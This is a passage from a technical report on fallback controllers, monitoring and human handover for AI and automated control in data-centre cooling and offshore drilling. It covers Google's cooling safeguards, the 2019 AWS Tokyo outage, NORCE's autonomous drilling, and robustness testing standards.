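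The site needs a separate, more frequent signal to detect loss of contact with the controller. If the controller sends updates every five minutes and the site waits for two missed updates, it will have gone ten minutes without instructions. A short "still running" message every ten seconds adds almost no load and shortens the wait to about half a minute.

In cooling, the monitor can be sensitive because needless switches to the fallback reduce the energy saving only slightly. If it switches needlessly once a week and the fallback then runs for six hours, the AI loses 3.6% of its operating time, and a 9% energy saving becomes about 8.7%. However, each switch also puts some strain on the machinery and can itself go wrong.

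#### Smooth transfer and return to AI control

A careless handover can cause its own disturbance. Many fallback controllers are of the PID type and add up past errors. While the AI is in charge, the fallback has no influence on the temperature, so its accumulated term can grow without limit. The usual remedy is to reset that term at the moment of transfer, so that the fallback's first output matches the current position of the equipment:

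accumulated term = current position − (gain × present error)

If a valve is 40% open, the air is 2 °C too warm and the gain is 5% per degree, the accumulated term should start at 30%. The valve then stays at 40% and opens further as needed. If the term had grown to 80% in the meantime, the valve would jump to 90%, and the sudden change would disturb the pumps and neighbouring valves.

A gradual transfer suits a planned exit from AI control, but if the hall is overheating, the plant needs to switch immediately to full cooling. Designers should therefore choose the handover method separately for each trigger.

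Returning control to the AI takes more care than switching to the fallback. The fallback soon cools the hall, which removes the condition that triggered it. If the AI then resumes automatically and does the same thing again, control passes back and forth and the chillers start and stop repeatedly. Setting a lower temperature threshold for returning to the AI than for leaving it prevents the worst of this, as does a minimum time in fallback, but neither is evidence that anyone has found the cause. It seems wise to require a person to approve the return, perhaps after the AI has proposed actions for a few hours without carrying them out. The approval should also specify the software version, since a controller that retrains every day, as BCOOLER did, may differ from the version that failed.

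### When the backup fails along with the AI

A fallback adds little if the same fault disables both it and the main control system. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Besides the shared temperature sensor mentioned earlier, the cause can be a shared power supply, network, clock or software library, or a technician who calibrates every sensor against one faulty instrument.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each of two protections fails on a fraction p of the occasions when the plant needs it, and a share β of those failures come from a cause that disables both:

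chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If two protections each fail on 1% of demands and their failures are independent, both fail about once in 10,000 demands. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in 900. A third protection with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. Making the protections more different from each other would reduce the risk more than adding another copy.

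Data centres have one protection that is nearly independent of the cooling controls. Many servers measure their own temperature and switch themselves off when they get too hot, without relying on the network or the building's systems. This protects the hardware but interrupts service to customers.

### Google's eight safety mechanisms in 2018

DeepMind and Google described the best-known cooling controller with published safeguards in August 2018. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that it grew out of an advisory system from 2016. Operators liked the advice but found it took too much effort to carry out, and asked for a system that would act by itself. The new software ran in the cloud and acted every five minutes.

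| Mechanism | What it does | What the published account leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Checks that the AI keeps within its safety constraints | How far those constraints are from harmful temperatures |
| Automatic failover | Moves the plant to a "neutral state" after a violation | What the neutral state is |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover | Whether an emergency failover is faster |
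| Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud and again at the site, against separate constraints | Whether both checks use the same sensors |
| Constant communication | Keeps the AI and the plant in contact | How long a silence the site tolerates |
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions that the AI has low confidence in | How often high confidence is misplaced |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | Gives the site a conventional controller to return to | How often staff test the backup |
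| Human override | Lets operators leave AI control at any time | How quickly operators would notice the need |

This is recognisably a Simplex design, with the neural networks as the untrusted controller, the conventional rules as the fallback, and the monitoring and failover as the switch. The system fails over if the AI violates a constraint, which is too late if the constraint is the physical limit but adequate if it is several degrees stricter. Gamble and Gao do not give the numbers.

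The second layer of verification is probably the most valuable. The site's own controls check every instruction against locally stored limits, so a fault in the cloud software or a corrupted message cannot by itself push a setpoint out of range. These checks cannot catch an action that is within range but wrong for the current conditions, such as setting a high but permitted water temperature just as a chiller fails.

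Uncertainty estimation covers some of those cases, because a network's confidence should drop in conditions it has rarely met. It is less useful against bad inputs. A sensor stuck at 22 °C still gives a familiar reading, so the network may be confident about an action that no longer suits the actual conditions in the hall.

Google reported that energy use per unit of cooling was 12% better than the historical baseline when autonomous control began, and about 30% better nine months later. Meanwhile, the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million, and Gamble and Gao credit the improvement to the extra data. They may be right, but a comparison with past performance can't separate learning from changes in weather, load or equipment. The BCOOLER experiments used alternating days, which is a better design for separating these effects. The 30% applies only to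 cooling, so if cooling takes 7–30% of a site's electricity, the saving is about 2–9% of the total.

Google deliberately gave up some of the possible savings by confining the AI to a narrower operating range than the plant could have allowed, and planned to widen the range later. This is sensible practice, and it also leaves a monitor with less to do because the AI cannot get near the limits.

This account describes a system that is now eight years old, and it gives no counts of failovers, violations or overrides from which to judge how well the mechanisms worked. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues more recently tested an offline-learning controller that saved a smaller share of cooling energy, but they reported finding no violations.

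### Correcting an unsafe action

Switching to a fallback discards the AI's whole plan, even when only one part of it is dangerous. Some researchers therefore try to correct the AI's action instead. Wang and colleagues built Safari, one such method for reinforcement-learning controllers, and tested it in simulation.

They first showed why some protection is necessary. The common approach, reward shaping, subtracts points whenever the temperature leaves a permitted range, so the software has to overheat the hall many times before it learns not to. In 50 simulated days of training (4,800 control periods of 15 minutes), violations of the 32 °C limit exceeded 1,000. Some were more than 15 °C over the limit even with a target of 21 °C, so lowering the target did not solve the problem.

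Safari begins with imitation. The learning controller copies the existing controller from the plant's logs, which gives it a reasonable starting point and cuts the training it needs afterwards from about 400 days to about 50. From then on, a safety layer examines each action before the plant carries it out. It predicts the temperature that the action would cause. If the prediction is too high, it looks for the nearest acceptable action:

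choose a′ to minimise ½‖a′ − a‖², subject to predicted temperature under a′ ≤ limit

Here a is the AI's proposed combination of supply temperature and airflow, and a′ is the corrected one. If the AI proposed a supply temperature of 24 °C in the one-megawatt hall with 83 kilograms of air a second, the hall would settle at 36 °C. The safety layer could lower the supply air to 20 °C, raise the airflow by half, or combine smaller changes to both. Which correction is nearest to the proposal depends on how the engineers weigh a degree against a kilogram per second, and that weighting also affects the energy bill.

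Prediction is the hard part because logs from steady plants rarely include overheating. A neural network trained on safe operation predicted unsafe temperatures badly. Its average error fell below 0.5 °C only after training on random experiments that included overheating. Wang and colleagues instead used a heat-balance equation with one unknown parameter, which they fitted to the safe logs. The rest of the equation came from known physics, so it extrapolated much better than the network trained on safe operation, with an average error below 0.9 °C. The search for a corrected action took at most 0.2 seconds. A more cautious version assumes that server load will rise as fast as it ever has in the plant's records.

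The simulations covered two climates, Singapore's and Chicago's, and two types of cooling system. Safari cut violations by 94.5–99% compared with reward shaping, and saved 18–26.6% of total data-centre power compared with conventional control. Another version, for halls with uneven temperatures, saved 14% in a detailed airflow simulation of a room with 299 servers.

A working plant seems unlikely to match the energy savings in the simulation. The simulated saving, a quarter of *total* power, is about as much as cooling uses altogether in many data centres. It was possible partly because colder air lets the servers' fans slow down, which cut the servers' power by more than 20% in an early test. The conventional controller used for comparison adjusted only the supply temperature, while the learning controller also adjusted airflow, so some of the gain may come from controlling airflow rather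 than from learning.

The safety result is more persuasive, but it isn't enough on its own. If training would otherwise cause 1,000 violations, a reduction of 94.5–99% leaves between 10 and 55. With an average prediction error of 0.9 °C, an action predicted to bring the temperature to exactly 32 °C will often push it higher, so a real installation would need to set its limit some margin below 32 °C.

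The larger gap is that Safari's temperature predictions assume the fans and coolers deliver the requested settings. If a fan has failed, the predicted temperature will be too low and the correction may be far too small. Safari protects the hall from the AI's bad choices, but equipment failures need a separate safeguard.

Wang and colleagues also compared Safari with a form of Simplex, but their version switched to full cooling only after it had observed an unsafe temperature. This follows some earlier work on learning controllers, but it is a weak form of Simplex because the switching rule is meant to switch before the temperature becomes unsafe. The two approaches can also be combined, with a safety layer correcting ordinary mistakes and an independent monitor handing over to a fallback when the corrections stop working.

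### The cooling failure in Tokyo

On 23 August 2019, part of an Amazon Web Services (AWS) site in Tokyo overheated after several of its cooling safeguards failed together. The software was conventional, so the case is not evidence of how often AI fails. It is useful for studying failsafe modes because the site had two, and the company explained in unusual detail why neither worked.

*Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon EBS Service Event* (AWS, 2019) describes the failure of a central system that controlled and optimised data-centre cooling. The system ran on several host computers so that it could survive the loss of one. The failure began while the system was moving control from one host to another. The new host had to collect the latest state of the plant from other control systems and from equipment such as chillers and temperature sensors. A bug in a supplier's code caused this exchange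 to generate too many messages, and the control system stopped responding.

If the control system fails, AWS's cooling is supposed to go to maximum until the system recovers. This happened in most of the data centre, but in a small part the cooling shut down instead. Operators then tried the second safeguard, a "purge" mode that bypasses the control system and blows hot air out of the building, but it also failed.

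Servers began to shut down from the heat at 12:36 pm. With the control system down, the operators could see little of the state of the cooling, so they had to inspect and reset each affected piece of equipment by hand. They found that some programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run individual air handling units, had also stopped responding. Cooling returned at 3:21 pm. Most of the affected servers were back by 6:30 pm, but AWS had to retire some damaged hardware.

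Maximum cooling and purge both failed because each relied on the same small controllers to pass on the command, although they had looked like separate protections. This dependence is the shared fraction β in the earlier formula, and making other components more reliable would not have compensated for it.

The failure also started in a part meant to make the system more reliable. Moving control between hosts is a fail-operational feature that a plant may not use for months. Every monitor and fallback that engineers add for an AI brings similar switching code, which needs as much testing as the controller itself.

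Ordinary drills might not have found the problem, because purge mode would presumably have worked with healthy controllers. The informative test is to disable a controller before requesting purge mode. By the rule of three, thirty successful transfers show only that the failure rate is probably below one in ten. Showing that it is probably below one in a hundred takes 300 successes, which would take two and a half years at a site that tests ten halls every month.

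In response, AWS disabled the kind of handover that had triggered the bug and trained its operators to recognise the condition and reset the equipment quickly. It also began rewiring the affected air handling units so that purge mode bypasses the small controllers, as it already did in AWS's newest data centres. The rewiring matters most because purge mode will no longer depend on the same controllers as normal cooling.

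Adding an AI to such a site would not have removed the weakness. A design like Google's returns control to the on-site rules when the AI fails, but in Tokyo the on-site control system itself failed. An AI's fallback therefore needs its own backup, in which a thermostat or relay can start a fan without any computer.

### Running a plant by hand

People are often the last fallback in a safety plan, and a 2026 survey gives some evidence of how ready they are. The SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical processes could keep running safely in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% said they could. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) gives the wording of that answer as "fully capable". Another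 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know.

The 40% is perhaps the more worrying figure, because operators who have never found out whether their plant can run by hand may be relying on a fallback that doesn't exist, without knowing they need a better one. Hinton reports that 16% of organisations have never formally tested their resilience plans and 29% test them at least once a year. 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

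Senior executives were far more confident in a separate SANS survey. All who answered expected production to continue if the company's office computer systems were fully compromised, including 62% who expected it to run on manual controls for a time. Jason Christopher, who wrote the report, cautioned that "an untested assumption is not a capability." The two groups answered different questions, and SANS does not say how many executives took part, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Seven security vendors sponsored the research, and several of them sell monitoring tools for industrial networks.

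The survey covers many industries and concerns cyberattacks, so the 15% can't be read as a figure for data centres or AI. Results vary by sector and by question. In SANS figures for water facilities, 61% had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually without their usual control screens, though no duration was stated. Water utilities often have hours of supply in tanks, which makes manual operation easier.

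In data-centre cooling, by contrast, manual operation is simple once it is under way. Staff can set the equipment to full cooling and leave it there, and a hall could probably run like that for well over 48 hours, though it would use more energy. The difficulty is switching over in time. If a technician needs three minutes to reset each air handling unit and a hall has 20 of them, the job takes an hour. The hall with racks but no chilled water would have warmed by 10 °C in under five minutes.

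People therefore work better as a second fallback than as the first. Until they arrive, an automatic default has to hold the temperature or the servers have to shed load. Staff also need readings and switches that still work when the control system fails, which the operators in Tokyo largely lacked. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to include AI in their incident response plans. For a cooling plant, that plan could name the person who takes over, the valves and fans to set first, and how many minutes there are to do it before the hall overheats.

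## Handing control back to people in automated drilling

In a server hall, the fallback can usually be more cooling. A drilling rig has no such default, because an action that protects the well during one operation can damage it during another. The fallback on a rig is also usually a person, the driller, who runs the machinery from a cabin and may not have been following closely while software did the work.

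In a set of slides, the drilling consultant Thorogood (2014) compares drilling with aviation and process plants, where steady operation is the norm. Drilling operations rarely settle into a steady state. If software fails during one, the driller has to take over a process that is still changing, with incomplete information about it.

### Why the safe action depends on the operation

The driller controls three main machines: the mud pumps, the top drive (a motor that turns the pipe) and the drawworks (a winch that raises and lowers it). Stopping all three at once in response to a failure can harm the well. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (Cayeux, Daireaux and colleagues, 2021), from the Norwegian research centre NORCE, explains that raising the pipe reduces pressure in the well and lowering the pipe increases it. Slowing the pumps too sharply can let fluid from the rock into the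 well, and speeding them up too sharply can fracture the rock.

In the earlier example of a 3,000-metre well, the pressure at the bottom is 35.3 megapascals (MPa) when the mud is still. Suppose the pore pressure is 35.0 MPa and the fracture pressure is 38.0 MPa. Suppose also that friction from pumping adds 1.5 MPa at the bottom, and pulling the pipe reduces the pressure there by 0.5 MPa.

| Pumps | Pipe | Pressure at the bottom | Position in the mud window |
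|---|---|---|---|
| On | Still | 36.8 MPa | Inside |
| On | Moving up | 36.3 MPa | Inside |
| Off | Still | 35.3 MPa | Just inside |
| Off | Moving up | 34.8 MPa | Below pore pressure, so a kick is possible |

Stopping the pumps is therefore tolerable here only once the pipe has stopped moving, and then only briefly. Drilling mud thickens into a gel when it stops flowing. The gel holds the drilled rock in suspension but can cause a surge of pressure when the pumps restart. Stationary pipe can also stick to the wall of the hole.

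### What happens when the software drops out

D-WIS uses the name Safe Mode Management for the actions a rig takes when an automated function fails or the rig loses its connection to another company's software. It resembles the Simplex pattern, except that the automatic part only gives a person time to take over.

The rig first has to detect that it has lost contact with the drilling algorithm. A patent document, *Automated drilling controller including safety logic*, describes a module that contacts the algorithm at a fixed interval. If communication breaks, the module opens a switch that disconnects the algorithm from the rig's controls.

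Next, the rig's control system has to select actions that suit the current operation. In NORCE's design, one module continuously tracks the process and its context, and another chooses the response. Both the tracking and the response have to work after the connection is lost, so they belong in the rig's own control system. An alarm then alerts the driller to what has happened, and the driller takes manual control.

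The next table shows a plausible response to the same lost connection in two operations. The right actions on a real rig would depend on the well.

| | While drilling | While pulling pipe up |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions at the moment of failure | Bit on the bottom, pipe turning, pumps on, hole deepening by 30 metres an hour | Bit off the bottom, pumps on, pipe rising at 0.5 metres a second |
| Effect of continuing the last command for 30 seconds | The hole gets 25 centimetres deeper | The pipe rises 15 metres |
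| Winch | Lift the bit slightly so that it cuts no more rock | Slow the pipe smoothly to a stop |
| Pumps | Keep running to carry broken rock upwards | Keep running to maintain pressure |
| What the driller needs to know first | The bit is off the bottom and mud is circulating | The pipe has stopped, and how long it can safely stay still |

Continuing the last command for half a minute after the connection is lost may do little harm during drilling, but it could be dangerous while pulling pipe. The connection check therefore has to be quick enough for the fastest operation. If the rig took ten seconds to start responding to a lost connection, pipe being pulled at half a metre per second would rise another five metres in that time.

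An alarm that displays only "automation stopped" would leave the driller to work out everything in the last row of the table. The manual controls also need to start from the machines' current settings, as with a cooling fallback.

D-WIS specifies that the safe state should last "at least a few tens of second". It gives no measurements to support that figure. The requirement behind it is simple:

duration of safe state > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

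If those take 5, 20 and 10 seconds, the total is 35 seconds, so a safe state that lasts 30 seconds is too short. Understanding probably takes the longest and varies the most, especially if the driller was looking at something else.

### Limits, fault recovery and safe modes

D-WIS separates Safe Mode Management from two other protections, which can act while the automation is working perfectly.

A safe operating envelope restricts commands before they reach a machine. If the well can tolerate a flow of 2,600 litres a minute and the software commands 3,000, the rig sends 2,600 to the pumps. In NORCE's system, the limits on flow and pipe speed change continuously with conditions such as depth, temperature and the amount of rock in the mud.

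Fault detection, isolation and recovery handles problems that arise in a well even though every command was within limits. If broken rock blocks the space around the pipe, for example, pump pressure rises. NORCE's software immediately reduces the pump rate and lifts the bit to stop cutting rock, then monitors how the pressure responds. If some flow is still possible, the software estimates a safe rate and moves the pipe up and down to wear the blockage away. If no flow is possible, it stops the pumps.

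Safe Mode Management takes over if such a recovery fails, or if the software or its connection fails. A single incident can therefore trigger all three protections in turn.

The operating limits and fault responses also apply when a person is in control, which is particularly useful just after a handover. If a driller misjudges the situation and asks for too much flow, the system still keeps the flow at the limit, provided the calculation of that limit doesn't depend on whatever has failed.

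### NORCE's autonomous drilling system

With those protections in place, Cayeux and colleagues built software that decides what to do next while drilling. It looks for the plan with the shortest expected time to finish the current section of the well:

expected time = time for the planned actions + sum of (probability of each incident × time to fix it)

Suppose drilling at full speed takes 10 hours but has a 10% chance of getting the pipe stuck, which would add 48 hours. The expected time is 14.8 hours. If a slower plan takes 12 hours and reduces the chance to 2%, its expected time is about 13 hours, so the software would choose the slower plan.

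Each action also changes the condition of the well and so affects the next decision. The researchers handled this with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. In simplified form, the best action a in state s is the one that gives the minimum in

U(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + expected U(next state)]

Here C is the immediate cost, including the expected cost of incidents, and U is the expected total cost from that state to the end of the section. An algorithm repeats the calculation until the values converge.

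NORCE reduced the state of the well to its depth and six friction values. Three are the actual resistance to sliding the pipe, turning it and pumping mud around it. The other three are the rig's estimates of these, which it uses to set its alarms. If an estimate is too high, the alarm may not go off when it should, and if it is too low, the rig stops needlessly.

The software can drill at one of five speeds, move the pipe up and down to clean the hole, or run a friction test. The slowest setting adds 40 seconds per metre, which would reduce a drilling rate of 30 metres an hour to 22.5. A friction test makes no drilling progress and carries some risk, but it improves the estimates that the alarms depend on.

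Measuring everything in time makes it easy to compare a delay with a minor incident, but it is much less suitable for disasters. If designers counted a blowout as 1,000 lost hours, a one-in-100,000 chance of one would add only 36 seconds to the expected time, so a plan that carried that risk but saved a minute would look worthwhile. The operating limits and fault responses have to rule out such plans, so the evidence that they work matters more to safety than the planner's efficiency does.

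#### Tests on a virtual rig and at Ullrigg

The researchers ran a detailed drilling simulator for five days to estimate how each action changes friction. The runs produced ten drilled sections and about 100 examples of each type of action, which is enough for a reasonable average but too few to rule out rare effects.

Cayeux and colleagues then connected a simulated well to an industrial drilling control system. They tested a 300-metre section of a well that ended at 1,300 metres and sloped up to 60 degrees from vertical. When actual sliding friction was higher than the estimate, the software recommended cleaning the hole. When the averages stayed the same but the uncertainty increased, it added a friction test. This is sensible, because an operator would also want to check a doubtful reading before relying on it.

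The published examples show how the software makes choices but don't compare its incident rate with human drillers'. Mud flow problems also mattered little because extra resistance in this well hardly affected pump pressure. The work excluded managed pressure drilling, running pipe in and out of the hole, and kicks that require closing the well. The researchers also acknowledge that real sensor data would be noisier.

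NORCE has since tried autonomous drilling on Ullrigg, its full-scale test rig. According to NORCE's *Autonomous drilling*, the system drilled 500 metres without human intervention. This is a considerable step beyond a simulator because the software had to work with real pumps, pipe and rock.

The sample is still far too small to show that incidents are rare, and a run without human intervention provides no evidence about handing control to a person. NORCE's next steps include a method of explaining the system's decisions and a demonstration on an offshore rig.

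Products with less autonomy are already spreading. DigiWells (2025), a Norwegian drilling research centre, expected that by the end of the year every floating rig on the country's continental shelf would have a system that NORCE had commercialised through Sekal. The system appears to be one of NORCE's established automation products, not the software tested at Ullrigg.

### The North Sea pilot

An offshore rig usually has software from several suppliers, and the programs' recommendations can conflict. One may recommend slower rotation to reduce vibration while another recommends faster drilling. *North Sea pilot shows potential for interoperability between different automation systems* (Whitfield, 2025) describes an "orchestrator" from the oilfield services company Halliburton that combines these recommendations and sends settings to the rig's control system.

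The orchestrator maps the acceptable settings for each concern, such as vibration or cleaning the hole, and overlays the maps. If cleaning requires at least 120 revolutions a minute and vibration limits the rig to 140, the combined range is 120–140. If vibration instead limits it to less than 110, no setting satisfies both. The driller can tell the software which concern to prioritise, so a person may still have to make the hardest decisions.

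Halliburton and its partners tested the system on two Norwegian wells completed in July 2024. They introduced it in three phases:

| Phase | What happened to a recommendation | What the phase could test |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | The driller didn't see it | Whether the advice was stable and relevant |
| Advisory | The driller had to approve it | Whether drillers found it acceptable |
| Active | It went directly to the rig's controls, and the driller could take back control at any time | Whether the connected systems could drill together |

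Shadow mode, then advisory mode, then active control is a sound order for introducing such a system. Shadow mode reveals obvious errors without putting the well at risk, but its log contains no evidence about settings the driller didn't use. Advisory mode shows some effects of following the advice, although a driller is likely to reject the worst of it. Only the active phase tests the software's decisions without the driller screening them first.

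Even in the active phase, remote operators verified each decision the system made, so the trial tested the system under closer supervision than a rig might have in routine use.

The main result was that the systems exchanged information consistently throughout each section. Whitfield does not report the number of rejected recommendations, takeovers or safe-mode activations. The pilot shows that products from different companies can work together on a real well, but it provides much less evidence that a driller can recover the operation when those products fail to work together.

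In Oilfield Technology's *Halliburton and Sekal deliver automated on-bottom drilling system for Equinor* (2025), Sekal's chief executive said that integrated automation had proved the "viability of autonomous on-bottom drilling". Halliburton's Oddbjørn Kvammen was more cautious about the pilot, telling an industry conference that "we're just scratching the surface".

### Known failures and missing records

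A well-control incident on the rig Maersk Gallant illustrates a failed handover. *Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations* (Ottermo, Wille et al., 2023), a study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, mentions the incident. The rig was using managed pressure drilling, in which the crew seals the top of the well and a valve on the outgoing mud helps control the pressure. A sensor failed and the automatic system opened the valve too far, which left the pressure in the well too low until the crew understood what was happening.

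A lost-connection alarm might not have helped, because the controller could keep running on a false reading. Freezing the machines would have been wrong if the valve was already too far open. A useful response would need both an independent sign of the error, such as a second pressure reading, and a valve position or control method that didn't rely on the failed sensor.

The driller also needs that independent information. If the screen shows the same false pressure reading that the software used, switching to manual control doesn't give the driller any better evidence for the decision. This is the common-cause problem from cooling systems, except that one of the two protections is a person.

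It is hard to tell how often such failures happen. Ottermo and colleagues studied incidents through documents, interviews and an industry workshop. They found no standard way to report incidents in automated drilling systems that would let companies share the information. Companies also lacked well-established internal rules on which incidents and near misses to report. If a driller overrides the automation and prevents damage, there might therefore be little record of it.

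Interviewees worried that more reporting would distract drillers, who already have a complex job. The researchers recommended automatic reporting where possible, with filters and common categories. Automatic reporting seems particularly suitable for takeovers, since the rig's software can record when a person took control and what the machines were doing. Someone could add the reason after the operation has settled.

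Without those records, a low number of reported failures isn't evidence of a low failure rate. The original Norwegian study dates from 2021, when only a few rigs had automated drilling systems. Reporting may have improved since then, but the missing counts matter more as the number of installations grows.

*Use of models in drilling* (Ottermo, Onshus and Bjørkevoll, 2023), a companion study, looked at the software behind these systems. Interviewees said a lack of education and training was one of the biggest obstacles to introducing it. They mentioned no specific standards for developing or testing the models. The researchers considered foreseeing possible scenarios the hardest part of testing. This difficulty is also why a person has to remain available for unforeseen scenarios.

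Problems with the driller's workplace make that harder. Alarm handling in control rooms and drillers' cabins still has serious deficiencies, according to SINTEF's (2025) guidance on assessing control rooms, which cites a 2022 publication by the regulator Havtil. The guidance also quotes a 2024 analysis by Bergh and colleagues that found too little attention to human factors in both development projects and operations. These findings are not specific to AI, but handing control back from an AI system depends on the same alarms and people.

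### Three scenarios from NORCE

A recent NORCE paper on human oversight uses three hypothetical scenarios to explore how handing control back to people could go wrong. Havtil's *Technical solutions for human monitoring and control in automated drilling operations* summarises the scenarios.

In one scenario, an autonomous drilling system makes decisions from uncertain data, and the driller can't see enough of its reasoning to intervene in time. Displaying the uncertainty in the friction estimates might help with a system like NORCE's. A driller could then see the estimates becoming less certain before the pipe became hard to move.

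In another scenario, AI controls well pressure while a person supervises. If the screen doesn't clearly show the basis for the AI's decisions, the supervisor may lose track of the situation. The Maersk Gallant incident shows why this is plausible. Besides the valve position, the screen needs to show which pressure reading caused the valve to move and whether other readings agree.

In the remaining scenario, a planning tool based on a language model puts an error in the drilling plan, and people who don't understand the tool's limits follow the plan. Suppose the tool specifies mud with a density of 1,020 kilograms per cubic metre instead of 1,200. In the example well, that would reduce the pressure at the bottom from 35.3 to 30 MPa, far below the pore pressure.

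Safe Mode Management might never activate in that case, since every machine and connection could be working properly. The operating limits could also be wrong if they came from the same faulty plan. An independent calculation before drilling would be better protection, and the driller would not have to find the mistake under pressure.

The scenarios are illustrations and do not indicate how likely these events are. They show that "human oversight" covers different jobs. A driller has to act within seconds or minutes, whereas someone reviewing a plan may have days. Rodica Mihai, one of the NORCE researchers, told Havtil that the information people need depends on their role, and that too much of it can make the situation harder to understand.

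She also pointed out that systems from different suppliers may assess the same situation differently because they use different data and models. The North Sea pilot makes this problem more pressing. Software that combines the systems' advice should therefore flag serious disagreements, not just calculate a compromise.

### Can a driller be a credible fallback?

Cayeux and colleagues designed their system on the assumption that a driller is always available, but warned that the driller's awareness of the situation may be "very low" while the software is in control. They responded by making the transition safer. Critics of human fallback would ask whether a few tens of seconds is long enough for a driller to regain that awareness after hours of passive monitoring.

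SINTEF's study of drilling models raises the concern that if the software usually handles everything, users may gradually lose their understanding of the process and become unable to intervene. Human-factors researchers call this being "out of the loop" and attribute it to lapses in attention, excessive trust, declining skills and a weaker grasp of the situation.

More reliable automation can make drillers' lack of practice worse, because they handle failures less often and have less recent experience when one occurs. Suppose a driller works 120 twelve-hour shifts a year, or 1,440 hours. If the automation fails once in 1,000 hours, the driller has to take over about once every eight months. If it fails once in 10,000 hours, that becomes about once every seven years.

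The driller may also be busy when the alarm arrives. An industry speaker quoted in Drilling Contractor's *Focus on communication and process critical to helping drillers manage evolving risks* described a cabin with six screens and 400 alarms and notifications a day, an average of one every 3.6 minutes. Many are presumably minor, which makes it easier to overlook the one that means the driller is now in charge.

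People are too slow for some faults. Helmerich & Payne's *Recovery Control Closing the Loop in Automated Control Systems* reports that the drilling contractor's software nearly always detected stalled downhole motors faster than drillers did. The company has an interest in that result, but it is plausible because software can monitor one pressure reading continuously. Such faults call for automatic recovery, with the driller involved only if recovery fails.

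The argument for keeping a person involved is strongest when the problem is unfamiliar. Ottermo and colleagues point out that people often handle unexpected situations better than models do, and that models can be more vulnerable to bad input. The Maersk Gallant crew eventually worked out what had happened. In JPT, the human-factors researcher Endsley argues that "systems are never fully autonomous" and that people need to be able to oversee and interact with them.

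Removing the driller would shift more of the judgement to the engineers who decide in advance how the software should respond. A speaker quoted by Drilling Contractor describes this shift already happening, with staff discussing how aggressive or conservative their systems should be. Engineers have more time to think than a driller, but they can't plan for situations they don't foresee.

The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different events. A driller is a reasonable fallback for a slow, unfamiliar problem if the readings are reliable and a delay is safe, but a poor one for a fault that develops quickly or has also corrupted the readings on the screen. An assurance case should specify which events a person will handle and how long they will have for each.

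Developers can test that claim by putting drillers in a simulator, letting the automation run normally for several hours and then making it fail without warning. The important result would be how long drillers take to make the first correct action, including in the slowest cases, compared with how long the safe state lasts. By the rule of three, developers would need about 60 successful takeovers in a row to show that fewer than 5% fail. Tests in which drillers know that a failure is coming would probably overstate how well they take over.

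Regular practice on the rig could also help, and it may add little drilling time. JPT reports that an autonomous directional-drilling system from the services company SLB drilled 25% faster than the same operation in advisory mode. At that rate, drilling one-tenth of the distance in advisory mode would add only about 2.5% to the drilling time. Advisory mode would give drillers a regular reason to follow what the software is doing, but approving recommendations isn't the same as drilling by hand, so they would still need some fully manual practice.

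## Testing robustness to faults and unfamiliar conditions

A fallback limits the damage when an AI system fails. To find out which conditions make the system fail, engineers have to create them deliberately, preferably before they arise in the plant.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the first part of the 24029 series on neural networks, defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No controller can meet that definition literally, because "any circumstances" would include a fire in the server hall. A testable claim specifies what varies, by how much, and which property must still hold. For example, an engineer might claim that no server takes in air above 27 °C when any one intake sensor reads up to 2 °C too low and server loads are 40–90%.

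ISO/IEC warns that "robust to inputs unlike the training data" is too vague a goal. Its example of a better goal adds that the inputs come from the same domain and that testers can use a listed set of metrics, but it still doesn't limit how unusual the inputs can be.

### What a robustness claim covers

The simplest mathematical version concerns small disturbances around one known input x:

for every disturbance d with |d| ≤ e, |f(x + d) − f(x)| ≤ B

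Here f is the model, e is the largest disturbance and B is the largest acceptable change in the output. Suppose a controller lowers its setpoint by 1.5 °C for each 1 °C rise in the room sensor's reading. If the reading is wrong by at most 0.2 °C, the setpoint is wrong by at most 0.3 °C, so the claim holds with e = 0.2 °C and B = 0.3 °C.

This is a local claim. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the second part of the series, states that a guarantee around one sample does not extend to others. A global claim must hold for every permitted input. Global claims are easier to write when each input has a physical meaning, which is an advantage for plants. An engineer can state the valid range of a water temperature, but not of a single pixel in a photograph.

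A small B isn't always good, because the controller's output should change in some conditions, such as when a chiller fails. A controller that always requests air at 22 °C, regardless of its sensor readings, has a B of zero but would not respond to a heatwave.

Robustness also differs from accuracy, which is performance in ordinary conditions. A model whose average error rises from 0.3 to 0.9 °C when a sensor fails is more accurate, but less robust, than one whose error rises from 0.6 to 0.7 °C. Under one method in ISO/IEC (2025), the draft third part of the series, a system is robust if its drop in performance stays below a threshold. A model that performs equally badly in all conditions could meet that criterion, so a plant also needs an absolute limit on error.

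Reliability concerns how often a system fails in the mix of conditions it actually meets, so a controller that can't cope with a chiller fault may run reliably for years if no chiller fails. Security concerns who can reach the system and alter its inputs. A robustness test can show how a falsified reading would affect the system, but not how hard it would be to send one.

The disturbances themselves come from different sources, and each needs a different kind of test.

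| Source | Example in cooling | Example in drilling | What the test has to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise and faults | A temperature sensor drifts | A pit-volume sensor sticks | Errors that persist, as well as random scatter |
| Changed equipment or weather | Scale builds up in a chiller | The crew switches to denser mud | A plant that responds differently to the same command |
| Rare process states | The hall restarts with one chiller | A kick begins while the pipe is moving | Sequences that ordinary logs hardly contain |
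| Deliberate manipulation | Someone falsifies temperatures | Someone falsifies pressures | The most harmful error, since an attacker doesn't choose at random |

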